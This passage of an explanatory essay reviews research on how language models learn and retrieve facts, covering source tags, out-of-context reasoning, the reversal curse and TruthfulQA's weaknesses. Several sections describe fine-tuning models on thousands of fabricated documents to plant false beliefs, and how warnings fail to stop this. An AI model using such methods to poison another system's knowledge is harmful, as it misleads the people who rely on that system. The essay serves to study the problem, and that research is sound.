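A source cue also affects how much a network can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on biographies of invented people. When each fact appeared 100 times and the training data contained nothing else, the networks stored about 1 bit of facts per parameter. Adding seven tokens of junk for every useful token cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting one special token in front of every useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two.

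The network received no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of every paragraph from that site. Web datasets can include such marks if their developers keep them. Without any special token, repetition reduced the 20-fold loss to threefold when each useful fact appeared 300 times and to 1.3-fold when it appeared 1,000 times.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" has a different meaning here. A text was useful if its subjects kept recurring, whether or not it agreed with other texts. By that standard, a website full of widely copied remedies is as useful to memorize as a register of clinical trials. The experiment therefore shows that a network can identify text that is useful to memorize, but it leaves open whether such text is accurate.

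Citing famous names seems to do little by itself to make a model believe a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's assistant Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents for each of 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model adopted the claims to the same extent in each case. When they replaced technical terms with plainer language, the model adopted the claims less on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

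It did matter that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. This may explain why the result differed from the tag experiment, where text with the unreliable tag had repeatedly contradicted other text. The documents about cakes gave the model no reason to treat a famous name differently from an unknown one.

### When a weak source repeats itself

Assistants favour some sources over others when statements in a prompt conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. They measured how naming a source for each table changed the probability of each answer. The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about a particular newspaper. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers,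 and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's table over a social media user's. When the user's table appeared twice and the government's once, every model favoured the user's version, and the preference moved by 30 percentage points on average, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no new evidence. The average shift was 34 points when two different users supplied the copies. When the user's version appeared once with both users named above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table. Repeated text affected the models much more than the number of people behind it.

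The study tested assistants on text they were given to read, so it can't show how pretraining weighs a government page against a thousand copies of a rumour. It also doesn't show whether the preference for institutions came from pretraining or post-training. In one small model, fine-tuning together with a reminder to consider credibility removed up to 79 percent of the repetition effect and preserved most of the original preference between sources.

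Models can give too little weight even to an explicit statement about a source's reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with an answer from a predictor that was right 25 percent of the time and otherwise chose evenly among the three wrong options. Such a predictor names each option 25 percent of the time, whichever one is correct, so its advice carries no information. The two models tested still moved substantially toward the advice, even when the prompt gave the predictor a success rate of zero, which should have ruled out the option it named.

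### Documents that warn against their own content

Web pages often repeat a false claim to reject it. A warning that the claim is false is the most explicit source cue a text can carry. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each false document saying the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible claims. When asked, the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy, but it still adopted most of the claims.

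In 2026 Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues tested stronger warnings and named the result Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, on documents that reported the claim as fact. In the version with warnings, they added several sentences before and after each document explaining that the story was false and that no one should believe it. They then asked the model 50 questions about each claim and measured the belief rate, the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

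| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |
| Training on sentences that deny the claim (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

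The warnings removed only about 4 percent of the effect of training. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. In a smaller model, belief rates rose from 12 percent to above 97 percent even when labels called the story fiction or gave it a 3 percent chance of being true. The large model could interpret the warnings, however, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in a prompt.

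Next-token prediction offers a partial explanation. The document still describes Sheeran's victory after the warning, and the model reduces its loss on every sentence about the race by giving those words higher probability. When a document instead contains the sentence "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres", the model has to predict the denial itself.

A model can fit the text without repeating the claim elsewhere, though. Mayne and colleagues trained a model on the claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and added 150 questions whose answers did not endorse it. The model learned to deny the claim in conversation and still predicted new documents with warnings as well as a model that had adopted the claim. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training, the belief rate quickly rose, even though both ways of fitting the text had the same loss. They describe this as a bias in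 how models learn and haven't explained where it comes from.

The wording of a text that debunks a myth therefore seems to matter more than its verdict. A page that reproduces the onion remedy in full under the heading "Myth" resembles the documents with warnings. A page stating that onions in the socks don't shorten a fever resembles the direct denials. A page explaining what does happen, for example that most fevers fall within a few days without treatment, resembles the corrections, which more than halved the belief rate but did not eliminate it.

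Direct denials can teach a model to link the words in the claim they deny. The claim whose belief rate ended at 7 percent was that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, works as a dentist. After training on denials, the model denied this in open conversation but still tended to fill a gap in a sentence about him with "dentist", because the name and the profession had appeared together so often. When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the loss, the belief rate fell to 1.6 percent.

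### The dispute over pretraining

These results come from fine-tuning on thousands of documents about a single claim, and critics doubt that the same happens in pretraining. If it did, they argue, models would struggle with questions such as whether Harry Potter is real. Pretraining mixes a false report with much other text, some of which states the truth, so a model that adopted the false version everywhere would have a higher loss on that other text. Fine-tuning on one claim doesn't include this other text. Critics also suspect that the results depend on the training settings, including the use of adapters, small sets of added parameters that researchers train while leaving the rest of the network fixed. Mayne and colleagues varied the size of the adapter and got stable results, but they didn't train the full network.

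The researchers reply that the Harry Potter example is inconclusive, because many pages explicitly describe the books as novels. One of them also recalled an unpublished test in which half of the documents asserted a claim and half directly denied it. Belief rates were near zero for the least plausible claims. This fits the critics' view that competing text matters, but it doesn't contradict the researchers' main finding, since the denials were direct.

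Retracted scientific papers could provide a natural test, since journals often leave them online with a notice at the top. In rough early trials, the group found cases where a model gave a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. The model's training text may also have included the version from before the retraction and news coverage of the paper, so the group couldn't attribute the answers to the model ignoring the notice.

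Another observation suggests that a familiar type of text can lead a model to disbelieve a claim where a warning fails. One of the researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on documents describing an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023, with no warning that the story was false. In its reasoning, the model often recalled the earthquake but dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Pretraining had presumably taught it how disaster films relate to the news, and it had no comparable experience with paragraphs that declare the next paragraph false.

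Mayne and colleagues suspect that this lack of experience is the cause. The tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment gained their effect because other documents agreed with the text under one tag and contradicted the text under the other, whereas few documents on the web surround an otherwise ordinary news story with several sentences of warning. A small attempt to teach a model what such warnings imply gave mixed or negative results, though a larger one might do better. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a related experiment that fine-tuned models on documents about many invented facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the start. The models then treated new facts in their prompts partly as if they had learned them in pretraining, and the belief rate kept rising with the number of facts used in training.

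Folk remedies probably fall between the two sides' examples. Pages that reject the onion cure both say directly that it doesn't work and repeat the claim under a warning, while other pages recommend it without a warning. No experiment has yet varied the proportions of these three kinds of text in the pretraining of a large model.

### Claims that conflict with basic knowledge

A false claim is harder to train into a model when it contradicts much of what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 claims by plausibility, from recent events that could well have happened to blatant falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model usually came to believe the more plausible claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed more. The probability the model gave a false claim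 before training accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how well the claim took hold.

Plausible claims were hard to correct once a model had learned them. The model kept them after arguing with a second model that pointed out contradictions, after instructions to reason from first principles, and after longer reasoning. In one case, the reasoning of a model that had learned the false baking temperature mentioned that 350°F is the common advice and compared the two, but the model still answered 450°F. Larger models adopted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

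A model probably resists a false claim more strongly when the claim affects more of the other text it learns from. The inverse-square law affects the length of the year, the tides and the paths of satellites, so a false law conflicts with all of them. This resembles the cross-checks in Krestnikov's experiments, which counteracted a coherent false rule. Few other facts depend on whether onions shorten a fever, so the onion claim is closer to the baking temperature than to the law of gravity. The claim about Sheeran's medal sounds absurd, but it is also easy for a model to believe, because a different winner would change little outside the record of one race.

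Fine-tuning partly succeeded even with the false law of gravity. Afterward, the model used the inverse cube to solve physics problems and changed its estimate of how easily astronomers can find distant planets. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false.

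## Whether facts learned from records reach answers in words

Like the model with the false law of gravity, a model trained on hospital tables could answer differently depending on the kind of question. It might predict a patient's next temperature well because it has learned that onions make no difference, and still recommend onions to someone who asks about a fever. To avoid this, it has to apply what it learned from the numbers to questions asked in words.

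Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, calls this kind of step out-of-context reasoning, meaning that the model reasons toward a conclusion when none of the steps appear in the text in front of it. One of his examples is the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has probably combined two facts it learned separately. Learning from records is harder, because the model has to combine thousands of examples that each reveal very little.

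### Cities known only by distance and direction

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337". Each training example asked for the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another city and gave the answer, such as 11,800 kilometres from City 50337 to Santiago. The training set had 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each coded city, and none mentioned a country or a dish.

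One distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known city. A second distance, from another known city, usually narrows the location to two points, and a third determines which is right. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example came close to identifying the hidden city.

For distant cities left out of the training data, the fine-tuned models' distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average. When asked in words which city a code stood for, they named it correctly 56 percent of the time. They also did well on questions about the country. When asked to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for a random guess. Answering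 this requires a further step, from the city to its country and then to what people eat there.

A model might often say "Paris" whatever the code, so the researchers checked how often it gave each answer when asked about the other codes. Models named a city much more often when asked about that city's code. But every prompt, in training and testing, began by explaining that a company had given codes to cities around the world, so the models didn't have to discover that the numbers described places on Earth.

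The researchers chose famous cities because less famous ones didn't work. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned model mistook it for Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. It could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The paper gives no figures for this, but the result is similar to the onion question, since the measurements supported one answer and the model gave another that was more familiar from its earlier training.

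### Coins, functions and hidden bits

The other four tasks used the same approach with different kinds of hidden fact.

| Task | What one training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How strongly the coin favours heads or tails | GPT-3.5 could tell which side a coin favoured, but not whether a coin was biased or fair. GPT-4 could do both. |
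| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The formula | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones. |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Both models did better than chance but still poorly. |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values a probability of 80 percent on average. |

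The coin task resembles a noisy record most closely. In some training runs the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70 percent of the time, and in others 80 percent. Telling these apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked whether the figure was 70 or 80 percent, every model preferred 80, but those trained on 80 percent coins preferred it more strongly. The strength of this preference alone was enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

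The models also gave probabilities that were more extreme than the frequencies in their training data. After training on a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time, they gave heads a probability of more than 90 percent, although a forecast of 80 percent would have had a lower loss. The researchers suspect that post-training or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service may be responsible.

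Similar functions gave very different results. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but almost never did so for x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run they succeeded with functions as unusual as x + 883, which suggests they were not just recognising common textbook examples. Treutlein and colleagues therefore describe the ability as real but unreliable, and sensitive to the wording of the question.

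The researchers also put training examples into the prompt of a model without fine-tuning. With up to 200 examples, and without being able to reason in writing, GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task. For cities, coins and parity it did no better than the baseline. GPT-4o, a later model, did better on the cities but still fell short of fine-tuning. If a model can't find the hidden city when the distances are in its prompt, it is unlikely to find it by recalling them while it answers, so the researchers think the fine-tuned models learned the city during training. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

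GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers compared them. On three of these, it had learned the training examples no better than GPT-3.5, so its advantage lay in applying what it had learned to new questions. Later models may be better still. Tests that Ryan Greenblatt published in 2025 found that recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out intermediate steps.

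### How this differs from pretraining

The fine-tuning data consisted almost entirely of one kind of example. Each coded city kept the same code throughout, and the researchers phrased each question in several ways. In pretraining, evidence about a place or a disease is scattered among millions of unrelated documents that may use different names for it. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make the task harder, though they add that the greater variety of text might help.

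GPT-3.5 could also get from distances to French food because it had read about Paris and its food before the experiment. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked at what fine-tuning changed inside a network. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with an adapter attached to one layer. The adapter learned to add nearly the same vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the network's activity whatever the text was about.

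They then dropped the adapter and trained a vector directly, adding it only where the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as the adapter. They hypothesize that the network already has a representation of the city, which it uses for many purposes, and that training finds a vector that moves the code name toward it. But the trained vectors had little in common with the difference between the network's activity for "London" and for the code name, and training again from another random start gave a different vector.

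If this hypothesis is right, the model learned a new name for a place it already knew about. Similarly, a model that has read about useless treatments may only need to learn from the hospital tables that onions are one of them. But on the city and function tests, fine-tuning with adapters in all layers gave almost no correct answers, while fine-tuning with one adapter in a suitable layer succeeded. So whether the same examples lead to transfer can depend on which parameters training is allowed to change. Pretraining changes all of them, but on far more varied text.

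Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can activate a broad concept the model already has. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century, and it began to act as though it lived in that century even when the topic wasn't birds. The names contain nothing about railways or medicine, but a model that links them to the 19th century can also use what it knows about the period.

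*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested the link in the other direction by fine-tuning GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showing it sample replies and asking for the chatbot's name and behaviour. The model could identify Pangolin, which always replies in German, but had trouble naming Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Seeing examples of Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give that name. The model was better at describing a behaviour than at linking it to a name, so in this test it often failed to connect the examples to the earlier descriptions.

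### When the data and a statement disagree

In these experiments, nothing in the training examples contradicted the hidden fact. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested a case closer to the onion question by fine-tuning models on data and on statements that conflicted with the data.

One of their tasks used 300 invented weather reports, each beginning with the month and whether it was sunny or rainy. In one version, the chance of rain rose steadily from 20 percent in January toward 80 percent in December, but the researchers removed the reports for November and December. The training text also contained statements about those two months, such as "Almost all days in November were sunny". The researchers then gave GPT-3 the beginning of a November report and measured the probabilities it assigned to sunny and rainy.

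Without the statements, the model roughly matched the rising chance of rain up to October. For the two missing months, it gave chances of rain between those for October and January instead of continuing the rise. Adding the statements multiplied the odds of the weather they described by about 1.4, enough to raise a 20 percent probability to 26 percent. In another version, where the weather alternated between odd and even years, the statements had no measurable effect.

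A similar task involved profiles of teachers. In one version, 80 percent of the European teachers in the profiles were men, while separate statements claimed that nearly all teachers in one European country, which did not appear in the profiles, were women. For GPT-3 models with 0.4 to 175 billion parameters, the statements multiplied the odds of a female teacher by between 1.2 and 1.7, with only a weak trend toward larger effects in larger models. The effect was larger in Meta's Llama 2. The odds rose about fourfold in its 7-billion-parameter version, which would raise a 20 percent chance of a female teacher to roughly 52 percent. The effect persisted when the statements used words such as "men" and "women" instead of the "male" and "female" of the profiles, so the models weren't only matching words.

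Patterns in the data usually influenced the model more than the statements did. But the question always had the same format as the data, since the model had to complete a weather report or a profile. A question about onions looks much more like the statements. If models favour text that resembles the question, the same tendency that favoured the weather reports would favour the remedies page.

The statements also concerned months and countries that the data left out, so the two sources did not contradict each other. A more direct test would train a model on reports of a wet November and on the claim that November is sunny, then ask it in plain language what November is like. It would also have to vary how often each kind of text appeared.

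### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can fail to use a fact it has learned because a question reverses the order in which the fact appeared. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For facts like this one, where the description came before the name, the largest model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when prompted with the description. For facts where the name came first, it almost never produced the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data.

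This can happen because, when a sentence puts a name before a description, the training loss rewards the model for predicting the description from the name but not the name from the description. People learn both directions from the sentence, and so does a model that has it in its prompt, but parameter updates may affect only one.

The researchers tried larger models, paraphrases of each fact, more facts, and extra examples that showed other facts in both orders. None of these helped. They also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was correct 79 percent of the time. Given a parent it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4's post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals, but Llama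 1 base models showed the same imbalance.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the problem remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Models they trained on both ordinary and reversed text, with names and other chosen phrases kept in their original word order, did much better on reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a pretrained model with a billion parameters, which reached 50 percent on reversed questions, compared with almost zero without the change.

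*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping two parts of a sentence doesn't always produce a true statement. For example, every whale is a mammal, but not every mammal is a whale. A model that reversed every sentence would make new mistakes, so it has to learn which relations have an inverse.

The order of items in a record matters too. If a table lists each month before its rainfall, predicting the numbers teaches a model to go from months to amounts, but answering "Which month is wettest?" requires going from amounts to months. The function task suggests that a rule can make this reversal easier. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could often work out a function's input from its output, although it had seen only inputs followed by outputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could use what it already knew about inverting simple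 functions. A model has no such rule for getting from an invented piece of music to its composer.

### Stored in one wording, asked for in another

Some facts are hard to retrieve even when the question has them in the right order. In an earlier paper from the same series as their work on storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including birthday, birth city and employer. They fine-tuned the networks on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the other half, whose biographies the networks had also learned.

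When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the networks could reproduce the text but struggled to answer questions about it. Neither a larger network nor longer training fixed this. Varying the writing style or shuffling the sentences greatly improved accuracy, and translating biographies into French could also help. Linear probes showed that networks trained on varied text linked almost everything about a person to that person's name. Networks trained on a single text per person spread the information over the words of the biography, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve it.

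Varied biographies of some people also helped with others who had only one biography. Similarly, a model that has read about many towns in both tables and prose may be better at talking about a town that appears only in a table.

The order of training also mattered. Networks that learned biographies and questions together from the beginning answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half of the people. A web collection contains questions and answers alongside everything else, so training on it is more like this mixed training than like training on biographies and then fine-tuning.

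In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw only statements of the form "The capital of A is B". The other also saw the same facts in four other forms, including short entries, questions and dialogues. Both copies then received identical training on new capitals, written only as statements. The table shows how often each copy completed a request with the right new capital.

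| Request | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies scored equally well on the new facts in the original wording, and the first copy still scored zero on the last form after training four times as long. The second copy's advantage was limited, however. Its earlier training included entries such as "Capital of A: B", which are very close to the last two forms in the table. It still failed more than 80% of the time on the possessive form, which shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with that earlier training.

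The last few words before the answer made most of the difference. In a larger run with five kinds of fact, ending the list request with "is" instead of a colon raised the statement-only copy's accuracy on capitals from 0.2 to 81.4 percent. Copying the network's internal activity from just before the answer in a successful request into the unsuccessful list request raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 percent, so the network already contained the fact.

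The earlier facts did not need to be true. Earlier training that paired each country with another country's capital raised average accuracy on the two colon forms from 1.2 to 68.1 percent, and earlier training on currencies raised it to 94.4 percent. By analogy, a forum where people ask about fevers and get bad advice might still teach a model how to answer questions about fevers in words. That could make facts it learned from tables easier to retrieve, though the model would also learn the bad advice.

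Pretrained models show the same separation between uses of a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed 230 facts, such as the locations of company headquarters, as models learned to use them in different tasks. Facts that a model acquired on one task often failed to transfer to others, and the researchers found separate parameters that supported the same fact in different tasks.

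Numbers add a further difficulty. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes could read from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger. When the numbers were in different notations, the models did substantially worse at answering in words. Smaller models may not learn enough from tables. *MoMaTune* (2026) tested a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter model on filling in missing values in eight collections of mostly numerical records. The model scored 0.106, compared with 0.212 for a simple method based on column medians.

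### Rainfall tables and a proverb

An invented example shows what these results require. Suppose a rain gauge in the town of Orlesby has 120 years of daily readings, and 45 percent of the days in the forty days after 3 July are wet, whether or not it rains on 3 July. But a local proverb says that if it rains on 3 July, St Orrin's Day, it will rain for the next forty days.

A model predicting the table would soon stop relying on the proverb. If it gave rain a probability of 95 percent on each of the forty days, its average loss on whether a day was wet would be 2.41 bits, compared with 0.99 bits for a forecast of 45 percent, a difference of about 57 bits over the forty days. But someone who asks whether the proverb is true wants an answer in words, and several conditions must be met before the table can influence that answer.

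The model has to be able to tell when the two kinds of text refer to the same things. The table might identify the gauge as station 4471 and the date as 0703, while the proverb mentions Orlesby and St Orrin. To connect them, the model needs a list of weather stations and a church calendar elsewhere in its training text, and it has to combine these much as it combines Taylor Swift's birth year with a list of Nobel laureates. This was easy in the city experiment because the question used the same code as the distances.

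The wording also has to vary. If Orlesby's rainfall appears only as numbers separated by commas, the model may retrieve it only after a comma. A newspaper report that rain fell on 17 of the 40 days would help. Reports about other towns might help too, since currencies helped with capitals and varied biographies of some people helped with others.

A compact rule makes transfer easier, because one number can summarise thousands of entries. The 45 percent chance of rain resembles the bias of a coin, which the fine-tuned models could partly put into words. The exact rainfall on 19 July 1931 follows from no such rule, so the model would have to memorise it. But the rule that refutes the proverb is that 3 July makes no difference. A network can predict the table by ignoring that day, without representing the fact that it is irrelevant, just as the network trained on orbits predicted positions without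 a usable law of gravity. GPT-3.5 could identify which side a coin favoured but not whether it was fair. It may likewise be harder to discover that onions do nothing for a fever than that a drug works.

The model also needs enough examples. Forty days in each of 120 years make 4,800 entries, about as many as each coded city had. One dry day in the forty after a wet 3 July is enough to refute the proverb as people say it. A weaker version might hold that the forty days are wet 50 percent of the time after a wet 3 July instead of 45. If it rained on 3 July in 54 of the years and each day's weather were independent, a difference of five points would be about 3.5 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. But rain comes in spells. If five neighbouring days give only as much information as one independent day, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and the model would need records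 from other towns with the same climate.

The proverb needs none of this because it is already in words, probably ones much like the question's. Ankara's distances met most of these conditions, and the model still answered Istanbul. Later fine-tuning on correct answers may not undo such a preference. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) found that a base model's confident mistakes tend to resist this correction, though pretraining the model further on text about the disputed facts before fine-tuning made it less resistant.

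## What models say on topics where most writers are wrong

When a model repeats the St Orrin's Day proverb, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may never have learned what the rainfall table shows, or it may have learned it in a form it doesn't use when answering a question in words. It may also have been able to give the right answer, but repeated the proverb because the preceding text resembled text in which people repeat it.

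On a web page about remedies, predictions that match folk opinion have the lowest loss, so pretraining teaches a base model to predict text that promises a cure there, even if it also predicts trial records accurately. These two behaviors don't conflict, because each applies in its own context, and pretraining doesn't mark either one as the model's own opinion.

The wording of a question affects a model's answer because it indicates what kind of page the question is likely to appear on. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of the pages containing "Do onions in the socks cure a fever?" are forum threads, where the reply is "yes" 80 percent of the time, and that the rest are medical sites, where it is "yes" 5 percent of the time. The best forecast is then a 50 percent chance of "yes". If someone asks "Is there evidence that onions in the socks cure a fever?", and only 15 percent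 of pages with that wording are forum threads, the chance falls to 16 percent. If someone asks how many slices to use, and 95 percent of such pages are threads, the model gives a 76 percent chance to a reply that assumes the cure works. The forecast changes this much even though the model has the same information about onions in all three cases.

### TruthfulQA in 2021

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of how often models repeat popular mistakes. It calls a false answer that is likely in a model's training text an imitative falsehood, and contrasts this with errors in arithmetic, such as GPT-3 giving 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A model that predicts its training text better should make fewer arithmetic errors but more imitative falsehoods.

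The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong and threw out those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model.

With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions. A single human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, scored 94 percent. That score shows that the answers are easy to look up, but it is weak evidence of what the public believes.

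Larger models were generally less truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The design of the test could account for some of this. Many questions were included because GPT-3 had failed them, and evasive answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, which helps small models that say little. But GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used to select the questions, showed the same trend, as did a multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow evasive answers. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so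 the style of the questions wasn't the main problem. A later survey, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), classed the result as "unwanted imitation", in which a model repeats something undesirable because it was common in the training text.

### Later models and the flaws in the test

*New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported in January 2025 that the most capable models now often scored highest on the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Base models also seemed to improve with size, although it was unclear whether this holds when they write their answers freely.

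This reversal is consistent with the 2021 argument. A larger base model better predicts what people say about mirrors, but it may also be better at recognising which pages contain a question like "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" Many of those pages now probably debunk the myth, which would make the correct answer the most likely one.

Some of the gains may also come from the test's format. The original multiple-choice version offered one correct answer and four or five false ones, some of which paraphrased each other, so a model could look for the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 percent without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old one, which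 the creators took as a sign that models hadn't been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or six.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that the new version has a similar problem. A simple classifier labeled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly without the question, using six features such as an answer's length and how many negations and hedging words it contains. Negation mattered most, because the truth about a myth is often that something doesn't happen. Another group had trained a small language model on the answers alone and reached 83 percent, though that model could also use facts about the world it had already learned.

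Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs with the strongest cues to the correct answer, which left 476 of 790 pairs and cut their classifier's accuracy to 52.2 percent. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the smaller set as on the full one, with a correlation of 0.915. This doesn't show that the old scores were accurate, because the ranking would also stay the same if all the models gained about equally from the cues.

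The cues cause more errors when a classifier is trained on the test's own answers. The researchers trained classifiers on the internal activity of several models, using TruthfulQA's true and false answers. They also wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer was a long, hedged denial and the true answer was a short positive statement. On these pairs, the classifier for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly 26.7 percent of the time after training on the full set and 45.0 percent after training on the cleaned set. Both are below the 50 percent that guessing would give.

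TruthfulQA's questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so they may be in later models' pretraining data. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of such contamination, and Namjoo and colleagues say they can't fully separate it from ability. Contamination is also hard to measure from outside. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, searches the web for leaked questions. When GPT-5 judged the search results, the toolkit was right 71 percent of the time with Google and 54 percent with Brave.

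### One myth, asked four ways

In one survey, 93 percent of British teachers and 96 percent of Dutch teachers agreed that pupils learn better when they receive information in their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory. Experiments have found that matching lessons to these preferences has no effect on how much pupils learn.

For *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (2025), Richter, Spitzer and colleagues put 20 such myths to the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, 14 times each. Some prompts asked whether the myth was correct. Others were written as a teacher's request that assumed the myth, such as one for resource ideas for "my visual learners". The researchers then added a sentence to the teacher's request, asking the model either to rely on scientific evidence or to correct unsupported assumptions. The table gives the share of answers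 that accepted the myth or left it uncorrected.

| Form of the question | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The myth as a statement to judge | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| A teacher's request that assumes the myth | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| The request, plus "base your answer on scientific evidence" | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| The request, plus "correct unsupported assumptions" | 24% | 21% | 14% |

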